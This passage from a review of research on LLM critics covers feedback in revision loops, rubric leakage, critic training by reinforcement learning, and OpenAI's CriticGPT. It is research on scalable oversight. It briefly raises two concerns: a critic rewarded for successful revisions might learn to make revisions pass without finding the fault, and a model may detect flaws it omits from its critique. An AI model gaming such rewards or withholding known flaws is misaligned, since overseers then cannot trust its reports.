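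Sonnet gained 17 points on one benchmark and 26 on the other from bare rejections. Gemini gained 8 to 10 points, while DeepSeek and Qwen gained at most 3.3. Yen and colleagues attribute Sonnet's gain to its ability to reason about why its code failed. On the domain-reasoning benchmark, bare rejections raised the share of solved tasks by only one point on average across six models. The contrast makes sense because a model can find a bug by tracing through a program, but rereading an essay won't reveal a criterion it never considered.

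Seeing the failed tests added another 13 to 56 points. Failed tests show what the function should return, so some of the gain may come from clarifying the task rather than locating the mistake. Yen and colleagues excluded 15 of the 100 tasks because the tests called a function that the prompt didn't name, and they warn that other defects may remain.

### Revisions that ignore feedback or undo earlier work

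Qwen's gains were small partly because it resubmitted exactly the same program in 48% of its coding revisions. DeepSeek did so in 6%, and Sonnet and Gemini never did.

One of the tasks with an unnamed function shows how persistent this problem can be. The tests called `any_account_below_zero`, and the failed-test message displayed that name. Qwen gave its function a different name and submitted identical code three times. On its fourth attempt, it noted the mismatch and attributed it to a copying error in the task, but kept the old name. Its fifth attempt was the same as its first. Sonnet received the same message, renamed its function, and passed on the second attempt.

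To measure how often revisions followed the feedback, Yen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 label 842 revisions from coding, instruction-following and domain-reasoning tasks. It judged that 22% satisfied none of the requests in the feedback, 34% satisfied some, and 44% satisfied all. Revisions that satisfied none almost never passed. A second model labelled a sample and agreed on 80% of the cases, but agreement on the domain-reasoning cases was only moderate after correcting for chance. No humans checked the labels.

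Many revisions that addressed everything failed too, because they broke something that had worked. When GPT-5.2 reviewed the podcast, its first attempt failed requirements 4, 8, 11 and 16. The second failed 8, 11 and 16, the third failed 4 and 16, and the fourth failed only 4. The fifth fixed requirement 4 but offered to rewrite material that, according to the grader, it should have escalated, so it failed requirement 11, which the third and fourth had passed. If breakages were independent, a damage rate of about 2% per criterion, as in the table above, would spoil almost a third of otherwise perfect answers over 18 criteria.

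### Which part of the message helps

Seq@K compares whole messages, so it doesn't show which part of a critique makes it effective. In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, Ray and Goyal (2026) separated the message into its parts. They built a system called VeriHarness and tested it on 50 small text games, in which a player types commands to move between rooms and handle objects. The generator submits a plan of up to four commands and has four tries to find a winning plan.

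In one game the plan was to go east, open a chest and take a spork. The chest was already open, so the second command was illegal. The baseline message was that "command 1" (counting from zero) was not admissible. A fuller message gave the location of the failed command and the command itself, and the fullest also listed up to 12 commands that were legal at that moment. The list included a command to take the spork from the chest, which used the chest's proper name. The generator used that command in its next plan and won.

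| Feedback after a failure | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, games won | Llama-3.1-8B, games won |
|---|---|---|
| Original error message | 14 | 8 |
| Location and failed command | 18 | 9 |
| Location, failed command and legal alternatives, in prose | 35 | 29 |
| The same in labelled fields | 36 | 29 |

Nearly all of the gain came from the alternatives, and the labelled format made no difference to the number of wins. Locations may still be useful, because the second row only repeats what the generator could already see. The original message identified the failed command by number, and the retry prompt contained the rejected plan. The experiment also had no bare rejection to compare with.

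Giving the location of a defect can help a great deal when the generator doesn't already know it. *VeriPilot* (2026) studied repairs to hardware designs written in Verilog. Its baseline prompt contained the specification and a report of how the circuit's behaviour differed from it. Adding the true location of the bug significantly improved repair, and adding a correct reference model improved it further. According to the paper, the location helped because it saved the generator from searching for the bug and kept it from rewriting sound code. In the terms used earlier, this would raise *r* and lower *b*.

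The list of legal commands helped the generator write plans that the game would accept, but the generator still had to choose a plan that would win. The list's effect was therefore narrower than it appears from the headline numbers. With the original message, 35 of Qwen's 50 games ended on an illegal command, and only two did when the message gave the alternatives in prose. Qwen still lost 15 games with the prose version, so most of those losses had some other cause.

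*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) tested the value of including a counterexample in the rejection message. A model answered questions about which actions a machine must take, and a logic solver checked each answer against the requirements. The model had up to five rounds to repair a rejected answer. The rejection message varied, while the prompt and the verifier stayed the same.

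| Message after a rejected answer | Repair rate | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 12.1% | 55.4% |
| Bare rejection | 10.0% | 58.5% |
| The violated requirements | 59.4% | 80.0% |
| The violated requirements and a counterexample | 97.1% | 98.5% |

Here the bare rejection barely helped, while naming the violated requirement and supplying a counterexample each made a large difference. The same solver wrote the feedback and judged the repairs, so the figures measure how well the model satisfied that solver. They don't measure how close a counterexample came to revealing the required action. ARBITER, the code verifier mentioned earlier, also builds its feedback around failing inputs.

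### A critic that knows the correction

The cleanest test of removing the explanation comes from Chinese grammar correction. In *CriticGEC*, Chang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a critic that reads a sentence and a generator's attempted correction, then describes any remaining errors and any unnecessary or wrong changes. In one condition, they ran the critic as usual but showed the generator only its verdict. The critic's ability to detect errors was therefore the same in both conditions, and only the text that reached the generator changed.

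The generator, Qwen3-8B, revised each sentence at most once. In the table, precision (*P*) is the share of its edits that are correct, and recall (*R*) is the share of necessary edits it makes. The F0.5 score combines them as *1.25·P·R / (0.25·P + R)*, which gives precision more weight.

| Critic | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.73 | 11.53 | 19.03 |
| Qwen3-8B without special training | 20.37 | 8.42 | 15.87 |
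| Trained critic, verdict only | 20.05 | 14.12 | 18.50 |
| Trained critic, full critique | 47.62 | 42.22 | 46.44 |

With only a verdict, the generator made more of the necessary edits and also more wrong ones. Chang and colleagues call the loss of precision sharp, but precision fell by 2.7 points, about as much as recall rose. The untrained critic made the results worse than having no critic. Full critiques more than doubled the score.

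A typical full critique identifies an incomplete phrase and supplies the missing word. The critic never sees the reference correction at test time, so it can't copy the answer. But it learned from sentences in the same collections that supply part of the benchmark, and the researchers kept only training critiques that had led a generator to the exact reference correction, so the critic has in effect learned to do the task itself.

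Chang and colleagues also trained a second copy of Qwen3-8B to correct sentences directly. It scored 52.48 without a critic, higher than the untrained generator with full critiques. Adding the critic raised its score by only about two points, to 54.46. The untrained generator's larger gain therefore probably came mostly from the trained critic passing on knowledge of the task. The smaller gain is a better estimate of what a critique adds when the generator already has that knowledge.

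### When feedback gives away part of the answer

The same worry applies to critics that see a rubric. Their critiques can reveal the grading criteria to the generator instead of explaining an error that a careful reader could find. Some criteria in the domain-reasoning benchmark are very specific. In one task, a strength coach for women must refuse a request from a user on a men's netball team, and the rubric requires the refusal to explicitly give the user's gender as the reason. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused in all five attempts but failed each one because it cited the team instead.

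Yen and colleagues did not test giving the generator the rubric. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test on a different benchmark. Each of its 1,000 problems, drawn from 11 fields including law, mathematics and the humanities, has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no items, and an answer passes only if it satisfies all of them. In "self-refinement" the model could revise its answer for up to five turns with no feedback, and in "guided refinement" it received the items that its last answer had failed.

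Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved far more with guidance than on their own. Over five turns, Claude Opus 4.1 went from 18.7% to 20.8% on its own and to 98.4% with guidance. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 29.5% to 31.3% on its own and to 94.7% with guidance. Guidance helped small models less, and Llama-3.1-8B reached only 30.1%. When Lee and colleagues supplied half of the checklist items as feedback, models fixed the faults those items covered but still struggled with the rest.

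In self-refinement, the model isn't even told that its answer was rejected, so this comparison combines the effects of learning that the answer is wrong, what the criteria are, and which of them the answer fails. In an additional test that partly separates these effects, Lee and colleagues gave two models the complete checklist but no verdicts.

| Passing answers after five turns | No feedback | Whole checklist, no verdicts | Failed items |
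|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.3% | 75.8% | 94.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.6% | 48.2% | 69.7% |

About 70% of Gemini's gain and two thirds of Llama's came from knowing the criteria, before anyone pointed to a fault. If the domain-reasoning tasks behave similarly, much of the difference between critics with and without the rubric comes from information about the grading rather than skill at explaining mistakes. Sharing that information is legitimate in some uses. A client who knows what a report must contain can pass that on, and a test suite exists partly to define correct behaviour. But a developer who plans to add a second model without a rubric can expect a figure closer to the 36.8% in Yen and colleagues' table than to the 73.8%.

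But critics can also help without privileged information. In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) paired thirteen open-weight models as generators and critics, with up to ten attempts per problem. In their main runs, the critics saw no answers or solutions. On olympiad mathematics, generators solved 43.9% of problems on average when told only to revise, 48.6% with critiques from a copy of themselves, and 60.5% with the best available critic. On language puzzles that require learning new rules, the averages were 12.0%, 12.6% and 21.6%, respectively.

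These averages overstate how well the best critic performs, because the researchers identified it from the same results. A strong critic may also solve the problem and pass its solution to a weak generator, which would be another kind of leak. That can't explain every gain, because Qwen3.5-9B rose from 34.4% to 62.9% on the mathematics problems with its own critiques, although writing them took more computation than plain revision. The larger GPT-OSS-120B fell from 67.8% to 61.5% with its own critiques. Across all the pairs, the choice of generator explained far more of the variation in gains than the choice of critic.

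Cupiał and colleagues then gave some critics the right answer and told them not to reveal it. This raised the success rate from 19.5% to 46.3% on the language puzzles, but only from 36.2% to 40.8% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual pattern puzzles. A model audited messages for the mathematics and language tasks and flagged at most 5% of them as leaking information that made the problem trivial. If each message had an independent 5% chance of a leak, a generator that received nine messages would have a 37% chance of seeing at least one. Leaks could therefore account for part of the gain on the language puzzles.

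In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave a critic the correct answer, plus a worked solution where one existed, and used a program to mask the final answer in its messages. With these critiques, Llama-4-Maverick had solved 73.3% of the problems from a mathematics contest after ten rounds, 26.7 percentage points more than with bare rejections. The masking left the intermediate steps visible, so it's unclear whether the critiques helped by explaining the error or by giving away the solution. Even with this help, none of the generators corrected everything they should have been able to. A model reviewed Claude 3.7's remaining failures on four benchmarks and attributed 63% to 100% of them, depending on the benchmark, to Claude not following clear and accurate feedback.

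### Feedback from a source that has no answer

A compiler can't leak the solution because it doesn't have one. In *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, Li and Li (2026) used Lean, a programming language whose compiler checks mathematical proofs. For each hard competition problem in a set, they started from a single failed proof, varied the contents of the next prompt, and drew four new attempts. As a control, they replaced the compiler's error message with one of similar type and length from another problem, so the generator received the same sort of message with the wrong content.

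| What the next prompt contains | Qwen3.6-27B, solved of 167 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, solved of 137 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the problem and an instruction to prove it correctly | 45 | 34 |
| The failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| The failed proof and its error message | 40 | 12 |
| The failed proof and another problem's error message | 27 | 12 |
| The error message without the proof | 41 | 30 |
| Another problem's error message without the proof | 47 | 32 |

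When the failed proof was in the prompt, Qwen produced 40 solutions with the true error message and 27 with the wrong one. The benefit came mainly from 50 proofs written in obsolete Lean syntax, which the error messages exposed. DeepSeek-Prover gained nothing from the true message, perhaps because it was trained on an older version of Lean's library that lacked the new names. No form of feedback clearly beat a fresh attempt for either model.

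The failed proof itself caused most of the drop in performance. When it was the only addition to the prompt, Qwen reproduced it exactly in 17% of its attempts and DeepSeek-Prover in 61%. Showing a failed proof of a different theorem instead almost eliminated the copying and brought the number of solved problems back to 42 for Qwen and 33 for DeepSeek-Prover. Over 64 attempts on a set of 11 problems, Qwen succeeded 44.5% of the time with its failed proofs and error messages in the prompt and 62.8% with fresh attempts, though with so few problems the difference could be due to chance. On its own set of 11, DeepSeek-Prover succeeded 24.5% of the time with the failed proofs and error messages and 75.3% with fresh attempts, a difference too large to dismiss.

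Li and Li's advice that developers discard the failed proof probably doesn't extend to long written answers. When Yen and colleagues replaced a generator's earlier attempts with a summary, success fell by 14.4 percentage points on a medical benchmark and by 6.1 on the domain-reasoning tasks, but barely changed in coding. A medical answer that meets most of its criteria is worth amending, whereas a failed proof may contain little that a new attempt can use.

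## Training critics and generators on written critiques

Most of the experiments so far varied only the message passed between existing models, but developers can also train the models themselves. They can reward a critic whenever its critique leads to a successful revision, or use critiques to train the generator to make fewer mistakes without a critic. Both approaches have raised scores, but a critique can be rewarded without explaining anything correctly, for example if it supplies the solution or prompts a lucky retry.

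### A critic rewarded for successful revisions

Human experts can rate critiques directly, as they did to train OpenAI's code critic CriticGPT, but their time is expensive. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CTRL, a method that trains a critic for programming problems and judges each critique by what the generator does with it. The generator, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, stays fixed, and the critic starts as a copy of it. Each critique contains an analysis, suggestions and a verdict, and the prompt forbids direct solutions.

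The training set has 18,820 problems with tests. In the first stage, the critic gets help that it will not have later. A program runs each solution on the tests and turns the result into a hint:

- If the solution passes every test, the hint states that it is correct and recommends brief praise.
- If it fails every test, the hint recommends asking for a fresh start.
- If it passes only some tests, the hint gives a failing input with the expected and actual outputs.
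- If it crashes, the hint gives the error message and the code that caused it.

The critic uses the hint to write each critique but doesn't mention the hint. Xie and colleagues then remove the hints and train the critic to write the same critiques from the problem and the solution alone.

The second stage is reinforcement learning with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each output against other outputs for the same prompt. CTRL samples eight critiques of one program. The generator revises the program once after each critique, and the tests run on every revision. A critique's reward *R* is 1 if the revised program passes all the tests and 0 otherwise. Its score within the group, called the advantage, is

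*Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards*

If two of the eight critiques lead to passing programs, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The two successful critiques each get an advantage of +1.73, and the other six get −0.58. Training makes critiques with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely, so nobody has to label which critiques are good.

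The table shows results on CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems. The critic has no access to the tests. The F1 score combines precision and recall, and is averaged here over passing and failing programs. The columns for fixed and broken programs give shares of all programs.

| Critic | F1 of verdicts | Fixed by revision | Broken by revision | Correct after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
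| None | – | – | – | 7.9% |
| Untrained | 61.2 | 2.3% | 1.8% | 8.4% |
| After supervised training | 68.6 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 8.4% |
| After reinforcement learning | 69.1 | 4.7% | 0.9% | 11.8% |

Supervised training produced nearly all of the improvement in the critic's verdicts but did not improve final accuracy over the untrained critic. The whole gain in accuracy came from reinforcement learning, which hardly changed the verdicts. Much of that gain came from breaking fewer correct programs. Revisions broke 38% of the initially correct programs after supervised training and 11% after reinforcement learning. With the final critic, revisions still repaired only 5% of the wrong programs.

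When the generator received raw test results, 9.0% of its revised programs were correct. The share was 11.8% when an untrained critic explained the results to the generator, the same as for the trained critic working without tests.

CTRL trained on single revisions, but its benefits grew over several rounds. Each row below gives the share of correct programs on CodeContests.

| Generator and critic | No revision | One round | Five rounds |
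|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder with untrained critic | 7.9% | 8.4% | 9.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder with GPT-4o as critic | 7.9% | 10.7% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder with CTRL | 7.9% | 11.8% | 16.2% |
| GPT-4o with itself as critic | 20.6% | 21.0% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o with CTRL | 20.6% | 23.0% | 25.5% |

The critic helped GPT-4o even though it was trained only with the weaker generator. The gains were much smaller on other benchmarks. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, five rounds with CTRL raised Qwen's accuracy from 30.5% to 33.4%. With GPT-4o as the generator, accuracy there was higher with the untrained critic (35.5%) than with CTRL (34.1%).

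### What revision success measures

Scoring a critic by its verdicts misses poor critiques that reach the right verdict. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in *RealCritic* by asking people to judge critiques from CriticBench, a benchmark that counts a critique as good if its verdict is right. The verdict was right for 81% of the critiques, but the judges rated about a third of those as low quality. The judges also approved of most critiques with wrong verdicts, so it isn't clear how much weight they gave to accuracy.

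RealCritic scores the correction instead. A model receives a problem and a proposed solution, writes a critique and a corrected solution, and gets credit if the corrected answer is right. Half of the proposed solutions are already correct, so a model that changes nothing scores 50%. Six models averaged between 55.1% and 65.6% across eight sets of questions, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini scored highest.

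Because the same model writes the critique and the correction, it can ignore the proposed solution and solve the problem afresh. Tang and colleagues adjusted the prompt and checked the outputs to discourage this, but a model that did it would score well on easy questions. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct solved 96.7% of the GSM8K problems on its own, but scored 88.6% when correcting other models' solutions to them. No model's correction score on these problems reached 96.7%.

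When the models critiqued their own solutions, accuracy fell by 1.8 to 5.1 points for five of them and rose by 3.3 points for o1-mini. o1-mini gained most on two sets where its first answers had been far worse than the other models', so some of its corrections may have fixed simpler problems than faulty reasoning, such as the format of an answer.

CTRL keeps the critic and the generator separate, but its critic can still give the generator a solution or a different method. One of its published critiques concerns a program that should count the substrings of a binary string with at most *k* zeros or at most *k* ones. The program counts the substrings that meet each condition and adds the two totals, so it counts any substring that meets both conditions twice. For the string "10" with *k* = 1, it returns 6 instead of 3. The critique mentions this overlap, but it also contains a false claim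 that the program skips some substrings. It then recommends discarding the approach and checking every substring with nested loops. A program that followed this advice would count each substring once and be correct, so the critique would earn the full reward despite the false claim.

Programs revised after CTRL's critiques resembled the originals less than those revised after self-critique, with an average similarity of 0.31 against 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. The first stage of training also teaches the critic to request a fresh start when a program fails every test. Some of CTRL's advantage may therefore come from prompting more varied attempts, but Xie and colleagues did not compare its critiques with a fixed message asking for a different algorithm. The revised programs were also slower, and the share that exceeded the time limit on LiveCodeBench rose from 10.5% to 16.6%.

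Better feedback generally leads to better corrections. In *CriticEval* (2024), a benchmark that also rates the feedback itself, InternLM2-20B scored 10.3 for its corrections on tasks with objective answers when it used its own feedback, and 50.5 when it used human feedback. Yet the quality scores of the two kinds of feedback were close, at 7.5 and 8.0. Either the quality scores did not capture what made the human feedback useful, or the human feedback revealed more of the solution.

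Rewarding a critic when the generator's revision succeeds makes sense if the developer wants better revisions and will run the same loop in practice. But success is weak evidence that the critique is true. The generator can succeed after a false critique, or fail because it ignores a true one, as Claude 3.7 often did in Jiang and colleagues' experiment. Occasional luck does little harm in training, because a useless critique that precedes a good revision on one problem will precede bad ones on others. The greater risk is that the critic learns to make revisions succeed more often without finding the fault.

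Researchers need a separate check to find out whether the defects reported in a critique exist. ARBITER uses failing inputs for this, while DeepSeekMath-V2, which checks mathematical proofs, uses meta-verification, a second check on the criticisms.

### Critiques that train the generator

Developers also use GRPO to train generators, by sampling several answers to a question and giving each a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If every answer is wrong, the rewards and their mean are all 0, so every advantage is 0 and the generator learns nothing from the question. If a generator solves a question 1% of the time, 92% of its groups of eight answers will be entirely wrong. The hardest questions would be the most useful for training, but the generator rarely learns from them.

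In *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether critiques could help generators with questions they repeatedly failed. They first trained three generators with GRPO on 4,000 mathematics questions. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Base, still failed all four tries on 29% of the questions. Each generator then revised its failed answers after receiving one of three kinds of critique. The table gives the share of the failed questions for which at least one of the four revisions was right.

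| Critique | Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Incorrect" | 7.1% | 11.2% | 8.7% |
| "Incorrect", with the right answer | 6.9% | 12.2% | 10.7% |
| Step-by-step evaluation by GPT-4o | 55.4% | 67.0% | 20.0% |

The three critiques repaired 2.1%, 2.0% and 36.5% of Qwen2.5-7B-Base's individual failed answers. The 36.5% covers only the 60% of failures for which GPT-4o produced a usable critique. Over all failures, it would be about 22%, still ten times the rate for the other two.

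The right answer made surprisingly little difference, given that a generator could have passed the check by copying it. The step-by-step evaluations contain much more than a diagnosis. In the published example, about a sphere inside a cone, the critique goes through seven steps of the failed solution, then outlines the correct method and states the final answer, 7/25. The experiment shows that an explained solution helps far more than a bare answer, but it can't separate the effect of explaining the error from the effect of outlining the correct method.

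The training method Critique-GRPO uses revisions to give the generator a training signal when all its answers are wrong. The generator writes seven answers to a question. If all seven are wrong, it revises each one after a critique, and the method adds one revision to the group, choosing a correct one if there is any. A correct revision raises the mean reward of the eight answers from 0 to 1/8. Critique-GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so the correct revision gets an advantage of 7/8 and each wrong answer gets −1/8. The generator then learns to produce the revised answer from the question alone. The method also strengthens the update for parts of the revision that the generator would have been unlikely to write itself.

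Zhang and colleagues tested the trained generators on eight benchmarks without a critic. The closest comparison is Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that, like their method, omits the standard deviation but uses only right-or-wrong rewards.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B-Base, average accuracy | Qwen3-8B, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 53.2% |
| Dr. GRPO | 42.7% | 64.5% |
| Critique-GRPO, "incorrect" | 44.6% | 66.0% |
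| Critique-GRPO, "incorrect" with the right answer | 45.3% | 66.3% |
| Critique-GRPO, step-by-step evaluation | 47.1% | 68.3% |

Marking answers "incorrect", without a critique, produced about two fifths of the gain over Dr. GRPO that step-by-step critiques did. For Qwen2.5-7B-Base, almost two thirds of the total gain from step-by-step critiques came from one small contest benchmark, where accuracy was 40.0% with Dr. GRPO, 55.0% with "incorrect" alone and 62.5% with step-by-step critiques. Among the method's parts, adding critique-guided revisions contributed 0.6 points, preferring correct revisions 0.7, and the extra weighting 3.1.

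More detailed critiques did not always help, as those of about 2,079 tokens (words or pieces of words) led to an average of 46.0%, slightly below the 47.1% from critiques of about 683 tokens. A stronger critic wasn't necessary either. Qwen3-8B reached 68.1% when it wrote its own critiques with the right answers for reference, almost the same as with GPT-4o's critiques. Without the answers, it reached 66.1%, close to the result for "incorrect" alone.

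### Replacing the critique with a generic message

*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) provides the control that CTRL lacks, but for a different kind of training called on-policy distillation. A small student model writes a solution, and a larger teacher model scores each token by the probability it assigns to that token. The student learns to write tokens that the teacher scores highly.

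This works badly after the student makes a mistake, because the teacher tends to continue the faulty reasoning. On problems that the teacher could usually solve, its accuracy fell from 82% when it started from scratch to 29% when it continued from near the end of a wrong solution. The teacher could still recognize mistakes. A model acting as judge found that 73% to 81% of the errors the teacher reported were real, regardless of how likely the teacher was to recover from them.

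The paper's method, CriticOPD, uses this ability. The teacher is given the correct answer and lists the errors in the student's solution, quoting each faulty sentence and suggesting a fix. The student keeps its solution through the end of the paragraph containing the last listed error, then continues from there with the critique and the answer in its context. The teacher scores the continuation with the critique in its context, while the student learns to produce it without the critique.

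The next experiment varied the feedback given to a student model with 1.7 billion parameters. The generic message was "Your solution contains errors. Check the previous reasoning and redo it." Each average covers six mathematics benchmarks and comes from one training run.

| Feedback during training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Critique and right answer | 54.6% |
| Critique alone | 53.7% |
| Generic message | 53.1% |
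| Right answer alone | 48.7% |
| Ordinary distillation, with no rewriting | 50.2% |

The generic message scored only 0.6 points below the critique alone, which is barely more than the variation between training runs. Over three runs, full feedback averaged 54.7%, the generic message 52.9% and ordinary distillation 50.1%, so about 60% of the gain from full feedback required no explanation. The right answer alone did worse than ordinary distillation, probably because the student learned to state answers it hadn't derived.

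The generic message still benefited from part of the critique, because the critic chose to have the student resume its work just after the last error it found. As in Tyen and colleagues' experiment, a location can help even if the generator never reads it. The comparison therefore tests only the text of the critique, and a generic message used without a critic might do worse.

### Performance after the critic is removed

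CTRL leaves the generator unchanged, so its benefits last only while the critic is in use. Critique-GRPO and CriticOPD change the generator, and their gains appear in tests with no critic. The CriticOPD student also became better at recovering from mistakes. When it continued from the middle of wrong solutions to olympiad problems, it succeeded 2.3 percentage points more often than a student trained by ordinary distillation (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 3.6). When both continued from correct work, the average difference was zero.

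These gains depend on a high token limit for the student's answers, which averaged 10,200 tokens with CriticOPD and 5,300 after ordinary distillation. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, the full critique beat the generic message by 1.8 points. At 16,000, the generic message scored 50.9%, the full critique 50.3%, and ordinary distillation 50.0%. At 8,000 or fewer, CriticOPD did worse than ordinary distillation.

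Critique-GRPO's gains have also been hard to reproduce. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* includes a rerun that followed the official implementation but used other models.

| Generator | Before training | Plain GRPO | Critique-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 16.4% | 21.1% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 34.1% | 45.4% | 31.9% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 27.5% | 32.0% | 28.2% |

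Both Qwen generators did worse than before training, and the OLMo generator hardly improved. The rerun used different training questions and reported results after 40 training steps, while the original study trained for 300 to 400. The rerun suggests that the method is sensitive to its settings and that developers should compare it with plain GRPO before adding a critic, but it doesn't refute the original results.

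## OpenAI's code reviewers: CriticGPT and the Codex reviewer

CTRL rewards a critic for what the generator does next, so nobody has to check whether the critique is true. OpenAI has built critics for human readers instead, and people judge the critiques. Its first critics commented on summaries of short texts, and a later one reviews changes to whole software projects. When any of these critics reports more defects, it finds more real ones but also raises more false alarms, and somebody has to spend time checking each one.

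### Noticing a flaw and stating it

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. One text was a story about a quiet king who turns out to be a character in the video game Minecraft. A summary placed the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the summary should mention the video game.

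The critiques helped people find flaws. In one test, writers produced misleading summaries and recorded the flaw they had put in each. Other people found the recorded flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with a model's critiques. The writers judged 73% of the critiques people wrote unaided to be valid, and 71% of those written with the model's help, so the readers weren't just accepting whatever the model suggested.

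Saunders and colleagues also tested whether a model can describe the flaws it can detect. They trained one model both to judge whether a summary was flawed and to write critiques, then compared these abilities by using each to pick the better of two summaries of the same text. The first method used the model's estimate of the chance that each summary was flawed. In the second, the model criticised both summaries, and people rated how serious each valid criticism was. The first method picked better summaries, and larger models did not close the gap. Critiques worked better than the estimates when the task was adding six-digit numbers.

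The gap on summaries suggests that a model can have evidence of a flaw that it leaves out of its critique. Saunders and colleagues also mention a less worrying explanation. The model may recognise the writing style of a person whose summaries tend to be poor, and so give a correct verdict without knowing what is wrong.

The 2022 study also tested whether critiques helped the model revise summaries. They led to better revisions than a plain request to improve the summary, but only when the model wrote several critiques and used the one it rated most helpful. Writing eight revisions without critiques and keeping the best appeared to work at least as well.

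### Training on planted bugs

In June 2024, OpenAI applied the idea to code with CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family trained to find bugs in ChatGPT's Python code (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). Its critiques quote passages of the code and attach a comment to each, so the reader can see where each comment applies.

People can't easily judge critiques of ordinary code. A rater may not know whether an obscure complaint is true, or whether the critique missed something worse. McAleese and colleagues got around this by paying contractors to plant bugs:

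1. A contractor edits a ChatGPT answer to introduce a subtle bug, then describes the bug as if they had caught it in a code review.
2. The contractor runs an existing critic on the edited code three times and checks that it misses the bug at least once. OpenAI did not enforce this strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find.
3. The contractor compares four critiques of the edited code, three from models and one based on their own description.
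4. The contractor rates each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions, and on its overall quality relative to the others.

Four of the questions concern accuracy.

| Question about the critique | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Does it point out the planted bug? | Recall for one known defect |
| Does it miss any clear and severe problem? | Recall for all severe defects ("comprehensiveness") |
| Does it contain an invented problem? | False alarms |
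| Does it contain a nitpick? | Complaints too minor to be worth reading |

OpenAI then trained a reward model to predict how people will rank critiques, and used reinforcement learning to make CriticGPT write critiques that the reward model scores highly. The reward therefore depends on human opinion, but the raters can be sure of one fact, that the code contains the planted bug.

Planted bugs made the ratings of critiques more consistent. Raters agreed more often about whether a critique included the known bug than about whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. They also agreed more often on which of two critiques was better when they had a description of a planted bug. Critics trained without any planted bugs did far worse. Researchers have since used planted errors to test reviewers of scientific papers.

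The method's weakness is that contractors and language models make different mistakes. The planted bugs were more severe and harder to spot than the bugs people found in ChatGPT's unedited code. CriticGPT also learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs.

### Longer critiques and false alarms

McAleese and colleagues found that a critique with more comments was more likely to include the known bug, and also more likely to include a nitpick or an invented problem. To control this trade-off, they added a search procedure called force sampling beam search. A program forces the critic to start a new quotation from the code, so it has to find something to comment on. The critic writes four versions of the comment, the reward model scores them, and the best two go on to the next round, where each gets four continuations. The first round produces four critiques and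 the next three produce eight each, for a total of 28. The program then selects the critique with the highest value of

*reward model score + length bonus × number of quoted passages*

Suppose a critique with two comments scores 2.0 and one with five comments scores 1.4. With a length bonus of 0.1 per comment, the totals are 2.2 and 1.9, so the shorter critique ranks higher. With a bonus of 0.3, the totals are 2.6 and 2.9, so the longer one does. A developer can therefore get more or fewer comments by changing the bonus, without retraining the critic. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would help raters most.

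The rating form somewhat exaggerates the drawback of longer critiques, because raters use it to mark whether a critique contains at least one invented problem. If each comment has a 10% chance of being invented, whatever the critique's length, a critique with two comments has a 19% chance of containing an invented one, and a critique with five has a 41% chance.

One published CriticGPT critique contains both a serious finding and a trivial one. ChatGPT was asked to write a function that opens files only inside the directory `/safedir`, and its code checked whether the file's path began with that text. CriticGPT pointed out that a directory with a similar name would pass the check. This is a real security hole, since `/safedir2/secrets` also begins with `/safedir`. But CriticGPT also complained that the function opened files only for reading, although the task didn't ask for writing.

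Even asking for a single explanation can increase false alarms. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) compares three prompts across six AI reviewers. The reviewers rejected 10.6% of correct programs when asked only for a verdict, 14.0% when also asked for an explanation, and 16.0% when asked for a verdict, an explanation and a fix. They accepted nearly the same share of wrong programs with the shortest prompt (1.0%) as with the longest (0.8%). A developer could ask for the verdict first and request an explanation only after a rejection, though the comparison didn't include that arrangement.

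### People working with CriticGPT

McAleese and colleagues' main comparison on naturally occurring errors used ChatGPT answers in which a rater had already found a clear bug. Contractors who didn't know the source of each critique preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human's in 63% of comparisons. On planted bugs, they preferred the model's critiques more than 80% of the time.

The human reviewers were contractors with a median of five years' Python experience. They took about 50 minutes per review and could run the code, but they wrote fewer comments than the models and sometimes didn't know the library. McAleese and colleagues say that some people could surely do better. The test on natural errors included only bugs that a person had already found, so it couldn't measure how well CriticGPT finds bugs that people miss.

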